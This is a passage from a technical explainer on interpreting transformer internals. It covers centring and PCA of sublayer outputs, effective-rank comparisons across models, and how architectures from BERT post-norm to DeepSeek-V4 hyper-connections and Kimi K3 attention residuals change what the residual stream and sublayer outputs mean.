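The simplest check is to subtract the mean of each sublayer's outputs and replot them. Both clouds would then be centred on the origin, so a real difference would show up as different shapes or orientations instead of two clusters.

The analyst can also compare the directions along which the components vary. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be the first $k$ principal components of the centred attention and MLP outputs. The singular values of $U^{\top}V$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces, which *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses to compare attention heads. A convenient summary is the average squared cosine,

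$$
\text{overlap}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i=\frac{\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2}{k},
$$

where the squared norm is the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for orthogonal ones and on average $k/d$ for random ones. With 100 components in 4096 dimensions, the random value is about 0.024.

The third check is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network with random weights. If the separation also appears there, it can't be evidence that training caused attention and MLP outputs to occupy different regions.

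Nobody appears to have run all three checks on these plots, but the closest evidence makes an offset plausible. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) measured how much of each sublayer's output is constant in Phi-2, Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter model. The measure multiplies the means from two halves of the text and divides by the mean square. At layer 10, only attention had a sizeable constant part. It made up 45 percent of the attention output along the stream's average direction and 1.4 percent in the other directions, while both figures were 0.3 percent for the MLP.

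Even if the constant makes up only 1.4 percent of the attention output, it could be enough to determine an uncentred PCA. If the rest of the output were spread evenly over Phi-2's 2560 dimensions, each direction would hold only about 0.04 percent. Real outputs vary more along some directions than others, so the constant would stand out less, but it could still rank among the top components.

In an untrained copy of Phi-2, the corresponding shares were 96 and 86 percent. Tuomi explains this by describing an untrained block as a mostly constant filter. In Pythia-410M, the constant share of the MLP output fell from 40 to 15 percent in the first 128 training steps. An untrained network would therefore probably produce separate clusters too, perhaps even cleaner ones, because constants from different random weights are unlikely to coincide.

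Up to layer 27 of Phi-2, the average attention and MLP outputs each had a positive cosine, between 0.10 and 0.77, with the average state deep in the network, so both point partly in that direction. They could still point in very different directions from each other, because two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.5 with a third can be up to 120 degrees apart.

The model also uses this constant. When Tuomi removed the component along the average direction from the states entering layer 10, the share of strongly active MLP neurons rose about ninefold, and the next-token predictions changed more than 20 times as much as they did after removing an equally long component along a random direction. Subtracting the mean is therefore appropriate for plotting how tokens differ, but not for explaining why an MLP neuron is usually off.

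There is some evidence that attention and MLP outputs differ in direction, but only from a small model. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compares 11-dimensional subspaces of the weights in a transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream. The average cosine was 0.92 between the subspace attention writes to and the one the MLP reads from, but only 0.33 between the subspaces the MLP reads from and writes to. Random subspaces of this size have a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.29. Attention and the MLP must therefore write mostly to different subspaces in this model. Weights determine where a sublayer can write, but comparing them doesn't measure how much its outputs vary there, and a large language model may behave differently.

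### How many directions each component fills

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared the effective rank of attention outputs, MLP outputs and raw states in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, using 10 million vectors of each. They subtracted the mean first, so a constant offset does not affect the results. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 2,500, or roughly 60 percent of the 4,096 dimensions. MLP outputs and raw states were both close to 90 percent.

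The paper describes the pattern as universal, but its appendix contains exceptions. The table gives the effective ranks in the middle layer as percentages of each model's dimensions.

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Raw state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English text | 67 | 92 | 85 |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English text | 57 | 77 | 86 |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English text | 65 | 88 | 91 |
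| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 58 | 87 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B, GitHub code | 59 | 85 | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English text | 44 | 58 | 39 |

Attention outputs had a lower rank than MLP outputs in every case. But in Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, the raw states had the lowest rank of all.

Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions the model needs. They kept only the first $n$ singular directions of a signal, let the model continue, and computed

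$$
\text{loss recovered}=\frac{\text{loss}_{\text{zero}}-\text{loss}_{n}}{\text{loss}_{\text{zero}}-\text{loss}_{\text{original}}},
$$

where $\text{loss}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the whole signal set to zero. Recovering 99 percent took 39.1 percent of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3 percent for MLP outputs and 96.9 percent for raw states. If anything, the test was harder for attention. Zeroing one attention output normally does far less damage than zeroing the entire stream, so the 1 percent that may remain unrecovered is a much smaller amount of loss.

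The low rank comes partly from the output matrix $W^O$, which maps the joined outputs of all heads, $Z$, into the residual stream. Along a unit direction $e$, the variance of the attention output is

$$
\mathrm{Var}(ZW^{O}e)=\mathrm{Var}(Z\hat v)\,\lVert v\rVert^2,\qquad v=W^{O}e,\quad \hat v=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.
$$

The first factor is how much the heads vary along the matching direction, and the second is how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks it. For the directions of largest variance, the singular values of the attention output follow those of $Z$. The steep drop among the smallest singular values comes mainly from $W^O$.

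Even untrained weights would cause some of this drop. If $Z$ varied equally in all directions, a random 4096 × 4096 output matrix would reduce the effective rank to about 80 percent. The last MLP matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 inputs and 4096 outputs, and a random matrix of that shape would give about 96 percent. The different shapes of the two matrices may explain much of the gap between attention and MLPs. An untrained network would also be a useful baseline here.

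Attention and MLP outputs can differ in rank and still occupy overlapping regions. Two subspaces that span 60 and 90 percent of a space's dimensions must overlap in at least 50 percent of them. Effective rank is not a strict count of dimensions, but the arithmetic suggests that MLPs also write to most of the directions that attention uses. The two could still concentrate their variance in different parts of the shared space, which only a comparison of their leading subspaces would reveal.

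An effective rank of 2,500 is still very high for a plot, so two axes will usually leave out most of the variation in attention outputs, as they do for MLP outputs.

### How one direction can hold 97 percent of the variance

Wang and colleagues report an effective rank of 3611 for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, or 88 percent of its dimensions. A rank this high seems impossible given Delisle and Tan's finding that the first principal component holds 97 percent of the variance in the middle of the same model.

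Part of the explanation is that the measure uses singular values, while variance is proportional to their squares. Suppose one direction holds 97 percent of the variance and the other 4095 share the rest equally. The first singular value is 364 times as large as each of the others but makes up only about 8 percent of the sum of all 4096. The effective rank is about 2,760, or 67 percent of the dimensions. It would be about 1.5 if it were computed from the squared singular values instead.

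This narrows the gap but does not close it, because the measure can reach at most 67 percent when one direction holds 97 percent of the variance. With a rank of 3611, that direction can hold at most about 82 percent.

The rest of the explanation is that Wang and colleagues excluded vectors whose norms were more than five standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a fraction $f$ of tokens have one extreme length and all the others share an ordinary length. The extreme tokens then lie

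$$
z=\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}
$$

standard deviations above the mean, however long they are. For one token in 128, $z$ is 11.3, so the rule removes it. In this simple case, the rule works as long as fewer than one token in 26 is extreme. Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 3 percent without the first position, which is compatible with an effective rank near 90 percent. The two studies therefore agree about the ordinary tokens, and only Delisle and Tan's 97 percent includes the extreme ones.

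The rule can fail when extreme tokens differ in length. If 0.1 percent of tokens have length 1000, 1.9 percent have length 100 and the rest have length 1, the longest tokens raise the standard deviation to about 34. The cutoff is then about 175, so the tokens of length 100 stay in the sample and can still dominate the variance. This may be why the raw states of the Qwen models had such low ranks, though the table alone isn't enough to confirm it. Delisle and Tan's cutoffs at multiples of the median avoid the problem because the longest tokens hardly affect the median.

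### How each component changes the rank of the stream

The component with the lower-rank output can still raise the rank of the residual stream. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) found that effective rank falls to a minimum inside the network and then recovers, across 14 models answering multiple-choice questions. At this minimum, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4 percent on average and the MLP lowered it by 6.6 percent. The directions of these changes were the same when two models (Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B) were each tested on three sets of questions.

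This does not contradict the ranks of the outputs, because the effect of an addition on the stream's rank depends on where the stream already varies. Suppose the stream has variances 8 and 2 along two directions, and all additions are uncorrelated with it. Its effective rank, computed from the shares of variance, is 1.65. Attention adds variance 2 along the second direction only, so its output has rank 1, but the stream's rank rises to 1.89. The MLP then adds variances 8 and 1. Its output has rank 1.42, higher than attention's, but it mostly enlarges the dominant direction, so the stream's rank falls to 1.73.

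These figures are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because Eliasof computes effective rank from variances rather than singular values, and separately over the token positions of each prompt. One token with massive activations can therefore dominate the result. Since MLPs write these activations in several models, the drop at the MLP may largely reflect a few extreme tokens.

Eliasof repeated the analysis after centring the states and scaling each to the same length, and 91 percent of prompts still had a minimum inside the network. But this does not rule out an effect of extreme tokens. In a prompt of 100 tokens, one state of length 1000 shifts the mean by 10. If the other states have length 1, centring moves them all by 10 in the same direction, so the cosine between any two of them becomes about 0.99. Leaving out the extreme tokens before centring would be a better test.

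The minimum develops during training. In Pythia-410M, the effective rank was almost the same at every depth before training began.

### From the attention output to single heads

An analyst can also break an attention output down into the outputs of its heads. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, write the contribution of one head at position $j$ as

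$$
z_j=\sum_{i=1}^{j}p_{ji}\,v_i ,
$$

where $p_{ji}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position $i$, and $v_i$ is the vector it would write if it attended only to that position. When a head attends mostly to one token, its output is close to that token's $v_i$, so the analyst can trace a point in the plot back to a particular word. This is much harder with the sum over 32 heads, each of which may attend to different words.

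A single head's output can also vary in far fewer directions than the full attention output. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head's output is computed from 128 numbers, so it lies in a subspace of at most 128 of the 4096 dimensions. Two axes would show 1.6 percent of the variance if a head's output were spread evenly over that subspace, and 0.08 percent if the full attention output were spread evenly over 2,500 directions. Real outputs are less evenly spread, so both figures are usually higher, but the smaller subspace gives the head plot a large initial advantage.

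The size of this subspace is a design choice. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models that differed only in having many narrow heads or fewer wide ones, with 128, 256 or 512 dimensions per head. In the 0.6-billion-parameter models, wider heads generally gave the residual stream a higher effective rank in the intermediate blocks. Comparisons between models should therefore account for head width.

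The 32 heads of a Llama-3.1-8B layer have $32\times128=4096$ dimensions between them, the same number as the stream, so they could fill it only if their subspaces did not overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest that overlap helps to explain the low rank of the heads' summed output. However, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares several heads that do similar work, attending to the previous token, and finds that they largely write to different subspaces, although it calls this evidence weak. A plot of the summed output would hide this separation, as it did for the character-counting heads.

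An analyst could also plot the 128 numbers a head produces before the output matrix, since they determine everything the head writes. But each head has its own coordinates at that point, so plots of different heads aren't comparable. PCA may also pick a direction that the output matrix shrinks to almost nothing. The vector the head adds to the residual stream is the better choice for studying what the head contributes to later layers.

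Projecting every component's output onto one meaningful direction can show which heads to examine. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports such a test on sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name, where the model should continue with the other. The researchers had found a direction in the residual stream that affected this choice, and they took its dot product with the output of each head and MLP. Most values were low. Only one small group of heads, already known to steer the model away from the repeated name, gave different values when the order of the names changed.

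Single heads can also have constant offsets, and part of a head's output may depend only on the current token. Adler and colleagues estimate this predictable part by averaging over a large body of text, then subtract it from the head's output. When they ranked heads by the average size of the remainder, heads already known to use information from the prompt clustered near the top. A ranking like this is a practical way to choose which heads to plot, since Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024, too many to inspect one by one. The remainder is also better to project than the full output when the analyst wants to see the effect of context.

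## Models in which the three signals mean something else

The arithmetic so far mostly relies on two assumptions: the model adds each sublayer output, unchanged, to one running total, and every sublayer reads a normalised copy of that total. Many models break at least one of these assumptions, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, two of the largest open-weight models of 2026. As a result, the same analysis code can save quite different vectors from different models.

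### Totals that are already normalised

BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned by filling in masked words, normalises after each addition, as the original transformer did. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, give the equation for the attention sublayer, and the MLP follows the same pattern:

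$$
\tilde h = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h+a),\qquad h' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\tilde h+m).
$$

Attention reads $h$ and the MLP reads $\tilde h$ without normalising them first, so the raw state and the normalised state are the same vector. The sum $h+a$ is normalised immediately, and no sublayer reads it before then.

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *VisBERT*, plotted the vectors $h'$ under the name "hidden states". Their tool runs a question and a text through a BERT model trained to answer questions, takes every token's state after a chosen block and projects the states with PCA. In early blocks, tokens clustered by topic. In the third quarter of the network, the question's tokens moved close to the sentences needed to answer it, and in the last blocks the answer separated from everything else. The closest equivalent in Llama would be a plot of normalised states with gain, not of raw states.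 VisBERT also fits a new PCA for each text and each block, so its plots can show which tokens cluster together but not how a token moves along a fixed axis.

In a post-norm model, the normalisation after each addition shrinks the existing content. Suppose the state has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The sum has length 11.2, and scaling it back to 10 (ignoring the gain) reduces the old content to length 8.9. The smaller of the two BERT models that VisBERT uses has 24 sublayers, and after 24 such steps about 7 percent of the original vector is left. Post-norm models thus already include the kind of rescaling that an analyst applies to a pre-norm model by dividing each layer's states by their average norm.

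One can still draw a sublayer output as an arrow in a plot of BERT's states, but only after passing it through the LayerNorm that follows, with the scale fixed at its observed value. This can change the arrow's direction as well as its length. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much of the state after attention came from other tokens by comparing the norm of their contribution with that of the token's own. In BERT-base, the other tokens' share averaged 22.3 percent before LayerNorm and 18.8 percent after it. LayerNorm divides both contributions by the same number, which doesn't affect the share. The drop must therefore come from the gain and the mean subtraction, which shrink the other tokens' contribution more than the token's own. PCA on BERT's attention outputs before LayerNorm would therefore give some coordinates too much weight.

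### Parallel blocks

In GPT-NeoX and the Pythia models, attention and the MLP work side by side:

$$
h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{N}_1(h)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{N}_2(h)).
$$

In models that run attention and the MLP in parallel, both sublayers read the same raw state, so the forward pass has no state after attention, the third of Ning and colleagues' capture points. An analyst can compute it as $h+a$, but the model never uses it. GPT-J and Phi-2 have a single normalisation per block, so both sublayers read the same normalised copy.

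Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B, the normalisation before the MLP changed the direction of states more than the one before attention. Both normalisations act on the same raw state, so the difference must come entirely from their gains and biases rather than from the attention output.

Parallel blocks make it easier to compare attention with MLPs. In a sequential block, the MLP's output may differ from attention's partly because the MLP's input includes the attention output from the same block. In a parallel block, the MLP's input doesn't include that output, so any difference between the two sublayers' outputs must come from the sublayers themselves or from their gains.

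### Two vectors called the sublayer output

Some models keep an unnormalised running total but normalise each sublayer output before adding it. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on its open models of that name, describes RMSNorm on both the input and the output of every sublayer. For attention this gives

$$
\tilde h = h + \mathrm{N}_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{N}_{\text{in}}(h))\big).
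$$

Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 have the same arrangement, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. The Gemma 2 report describes the design as using both "pre-norm" and "post-norm", and the second term can be confused with BERT's post-norm. Gemma normalises only the sublayer output, while BERT normalises the residual sum. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) uses the clearer name "peri-norm" for models that normalise both before and after the sublayer.

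"Sublayer output" can therefore mean the vector before or after $\mathrm{N}_{\text{out}}$. The model adds the vector after $\mathrm{N}_{\text{out}}$, so plotting that one shows what a sublayer contributed.

A sublayer's output can look very different before and after output normalisation. For example, attention outputs of $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$ normalise to the same vector. Output normalisation also limits how much a sublayer can add to the residual stream in one step. RMSNorm cannot make a coordinate larger than $\sqrt d$ times its gain, or 48 times the gain in Gemma 2 2B, where $d = 2304$. Massive activations in such a model therefore need either a large gain or several additions to the residual stream.

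It is easy to save the wrong vector. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, Gemma 2's attention module returns the vector before the output normalisation. The library's `post_attention_layernorm` module normalises the MLP's input in Llama but the attention output in Gemma 2. Subtracting the raw state before an addition from the raw state after it avoids the problem, since the difference is always what the model added.

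OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises only the outputs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the attention step as

$$
\tilde h = h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attn}(h)).
$$

In OLMo 2, attention and the MLP read the raw state, and no normalised state exists inside the blocks. This undercuts the main argument for normalised states, because $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$ no longer give the next sublayer the same input. Attention removes some of the difference by normalising its queries and keys, the vectors it compares to determine which positions to read. The MLP receives the state at its full length. Normalising the MLP's output would cancel the effect of length if the MLP were linear, but it isn't, so two states that differ only in length can lead it to add vectors in different directions. Converting OLMo 2's states to unit length may therefore discard information the MLPs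 use.

Breaking the attention output into heads must also account for the output normalisation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) summed the contributions of single heads in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which has the same block design, and compared the sum with what attention had added. A correct breakdown gives a ratio of 1. The ratio was 3.05 when the output normalisation was left out. Multiplying every head's output by $\gamma/\mathrm{RMS}(a)$, where $a$ is the full attention output at that token before normalisation, brought it to 0.9999. In Llama-3.1, which needs no such correction, the ratio was 1.0008.

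### States of fixed length

Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, removed LayerNorm and RMSNorm altogether and kept every state at length 1. Write $\mathrm{Norm}$ for division by length, with no gain. The attention step is

$$
\hat a = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Attn}(h)),\qquad
h' = \mathrm{Norm}\big(h+\alpha\odot(\hat a-h)\big),
$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned vector of step sizes, and the MLP step has the same form. The raw state, the normalised state and the unit-length state are now one vector. Growth with depth cannot distort a pooled PCA, and the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance makes no difference to which neighbours UMAP finds.

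The sublayer output is harder to interpret, because $\hat a$ is a point the state moves towards, not a vector the model adds. Take $h=(1,0)$, $\hat a=(0,1)$ and a step size of 0.05, its value at the start of training. The state moves to $(0.95, 0.05)$ and, after division by its length, to about $(0.999, 0.053)$. This is a turn of 3 degrees, although $\hat a$ lies 90 degrees away. Every $\hat a$ also has length 1, so its length doesn't indicate how far the state moved.

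An nGPT sublayer leaves the state $h$ unchanged by returning $h$ itself, rather than zero as in a pre-norm model. PCA on the sublayer output $\hat a$ could therefore show the inherited state again, which plotting sublayer outputs was meant to avoid. Projecting the actual change, $h'-h$, is better. *Training nGPT* (2026) extends the design to models that mix attention with Mamba-2 layers, where the same caution applies.

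The approximately normalised transformer of Franke and colleagues replaces the final division with multiplication by a constant. They derive the constant by assuming that $h$ and $\hat a$ are unrelated vectors of length 1, so for a uniform step size $\alpha$ it is

$$
\nu=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha+2\alpha^2}},
$$

or 1.051 for $\alpha=0.05$. If the two are at right angles, the new state has length exactly 1. If they coincide, it comes out 5 percent too long. Norms in their trained model still rose somewhat with depth, far less than in a standard one. Raw and unit-length states should give nearly the same plot here, but it is worth measuring the lengths before relying on it.

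### Several streams at once

Hyper-connections replace the single running total with several parallel streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) writes the streams of one token as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. A sublayer $F$ changes it by

$$
X' = BX + C\,F(AX).
$$

The $n$ weights in $A$ mix the streams into one vector of ordinary size, which the sublayer takes as input. The $n$ weights in $C$ determine how strongly the sublayer's output goes into each stream, and the $n\times n$ matrix $B$ mixes the old streams with each other. The model recomputes all three for every token.

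Training can become unstable if $B$ is unrestricted. *mHC* (2025), also from DeepSeek, traces this to the loss of the identity mapping, which lets a state pass through a layer unchanged. Its remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the entries of $B$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. DeepSeek-V4 uses this version.

The constraint has a useful consequence for plotting. Let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones, so that $\mathbf 1^{\top}X$ is the sum of the streams. Because each column of $B$ sums to 1,

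$$
\mathbf 1^{\top}X' = \mathbf 1^{\top}X + (\mathbf 1^{\top}C)\,F(AX).
$$

The sum of the streams therefore behaves like an ordinary residual stream to which each sublayer adds its output, scaled by a single number. The sum does not behave this way in unconstrained hyper-connections. DeepSeek-V4 enforces the constraint with 20 rounds of rescaling that finish with the rows, so the columns sum to 1 only approximately.

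The sum is not a complete state, however. The streams $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ have the same sum as $(1,1)$ and $(1,1)$, but a sublayer that weights the two streams by 0.9 and 0.1 receives $(1.8, 0.2)$ from the first pair and $(1,1)$ from the second. The completeness argument for raw states therefore holds only for all the streams together. An analyst can fit one PCA to the states of all streams and colour the points by stream, because $B$ mixes whole streams without mixing their coordinates. A plot of what a sublayer works with should show $AX$ after any normalisation inside the sublayer.

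Streams that look alike may still differ in how they affect the model's predictions. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters and compared how the streams arrange the same tokens. In the middle layers the streams formed two groups, each with similar arrangements, but this grouping faded towards the output. The team then set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this undid. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one undid 75 to 81 percent. For streams 1 and 3, which were also fairly similar, restoring stream 3 undid 82 percent but restoring stream 1 undid only 67 percent. Plots of streams 1 and 3 could look nearly the same and not show this difference.

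*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a model with four streams that it never mixes with each other. One carries outputs from early layers across much of the network, while the other three mostly serve nearby layers, so averaging them would also be a mistake. The operation that reads the streams also normalises them, replacing the usual normalisation before each sublayer.

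### A new mixture for every sublayer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, abandon the running total. The model stores the starting vector $o_0$ and every sublayer output $o_1, o_2, \dots$, and forms the input to sublayer $t$ as a weighted average of those that exist so far:

$$
x_t=\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\alpha_{t,i}\,o_i,\qquad
\alpha_{t,i}\propto\exp\!\big(q_t^{\top}\mathrm{RMSNorm}(o_i)\big).
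$$

Here $q_t$ is a learned vector for each sublayer, and the weights sum to 1. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes out the next step, in which the sublayer normalises $x_t$ before working on it. There is still a normalised state and a sublayer output, but $x_t$ is not a raw state in the old sense, because the model builds it for one sublayer and then discards it.

A path through successive inputs $x_t$ no longer shows what the sublayers added. Suppose the stored vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and one sublayer weights them equally, so its input is $(0.5,0.5)$. The next sublayer gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and puts almost no weight on the newest output, yet the point moves a long way, to about $(0.9,0.1)$.

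It is more informative to plot the stored vectors and the input on the same PCA axes. If the columns of $W$ are the two axes and $\bar x$ is the mean, then

$$
W^{\top}(x_t-\bar x)=\sum_{i}\alpha_{t,i}\,W^{\top}(o_i-\bar x),
$$

because the weights sum to 1. Each input therefore lies inside the polygon that the projected sources span, close to the ones with the largest weights. Point size can show the weights.

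Large models store fewer vectors by adding up the outputs within groups of sublayers. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, reports that Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into 8 groups, so a sublayer can draw on at most 9 sources, each with 7168 coordinates. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with groups of four transformer blocks. Within a group, the model adds outputs in the ordinary way, so an analyst can follow a running total, but the total restarts from zero at the start of the next group.

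The two versions differ in how many sources matter. In a 24-block test model, Su measured this as the exponential of the entropy of the weights at the last point where the model mixes its sources. The result was about 19 for the full version, which had 49 sources, and 3.6 for a version with 8 groups.

### Which open models use which design

According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, among open-weight models released in 2026, Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, DeepSeek-V4 uses mHC, and GLM-5.3-Flash uses mHC with four streams. The changes Raschka lists for K3.1 Pro concern how it attends to earlier tokens, so it presumably keeps K3's residual design. Gemma 4 normalises both sublayer inputs and outputs.

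The released code can settle whether a model uses attention residuals, but the model's name is not always enough. The same notes describe attention residuals as already part of Kimi Linear, an earlier model from the same company. However, Raschka explains in *Attention Residuals* that the released Kimi Linear weights use ordinary addition and that the version with attention residuals was a separate experiment.

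| Design | Raw state | Normalised state | Sublayer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (GPT-2, Llama) | running total | copy that each sublayer reads | added unchanged |
| Post-norm (BERT) | normalised total | same vector | added, then rescaled with the total |
| Parallel (Pythia) | running total, none between attention and MLP | one or two copies of the same state | both added together |
| Inputs and outputs normalised (Gemma 2 to 4) | running total | copy that each sublayer reads | normalised, then added |
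| Outputs normalised (OLMo 2 and 3) | running total, read directly | none inside blocks | normalised, then added |
| Fixed length (nGPT) | vector of length 1 | same vector | point the state moves towards |
| Constrained hyper-connections (DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.3-Flash) | several streams | from a mixture of the streams | added to each stream with its own weight |
| Attention residuals (Kimi K3) | no single total, only stored vectors | from a mixture of stored vectors | stored, alone or in a group sum |

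Given the differences in the table, norm growth in a pre-norm model is not comparable with norm growth in BERT or nGPT, whose designs fix or nearly fix the length of the state. VisBERT's plots are not comparable with plots of raw Llama states, and Llama's state after attention has no counterpart in Pythia. Llama's attention output corresponds to Gemma's only after Gemma's output normalisation. No single stream of DeepSeek-V4 corresponds to Llama's residual stream. The sum of the streams accumulates as Llama's residual stream does, and the mixed input matches it in what a sublayer can read.

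The vector that a sublayer reads is the safest signal for comparing designs because every design in the table has one. OLMo 2 does not normalise this vector, so its length holds information that the MLPs can use. Dividing by the length makes the vector comparable with those in the other designs but discards that information. Even then, only the arrangement of the tokens is comparable, because separately trained models do not share coordinates, so PC1 in one has no fixed relation to PC1 in another.
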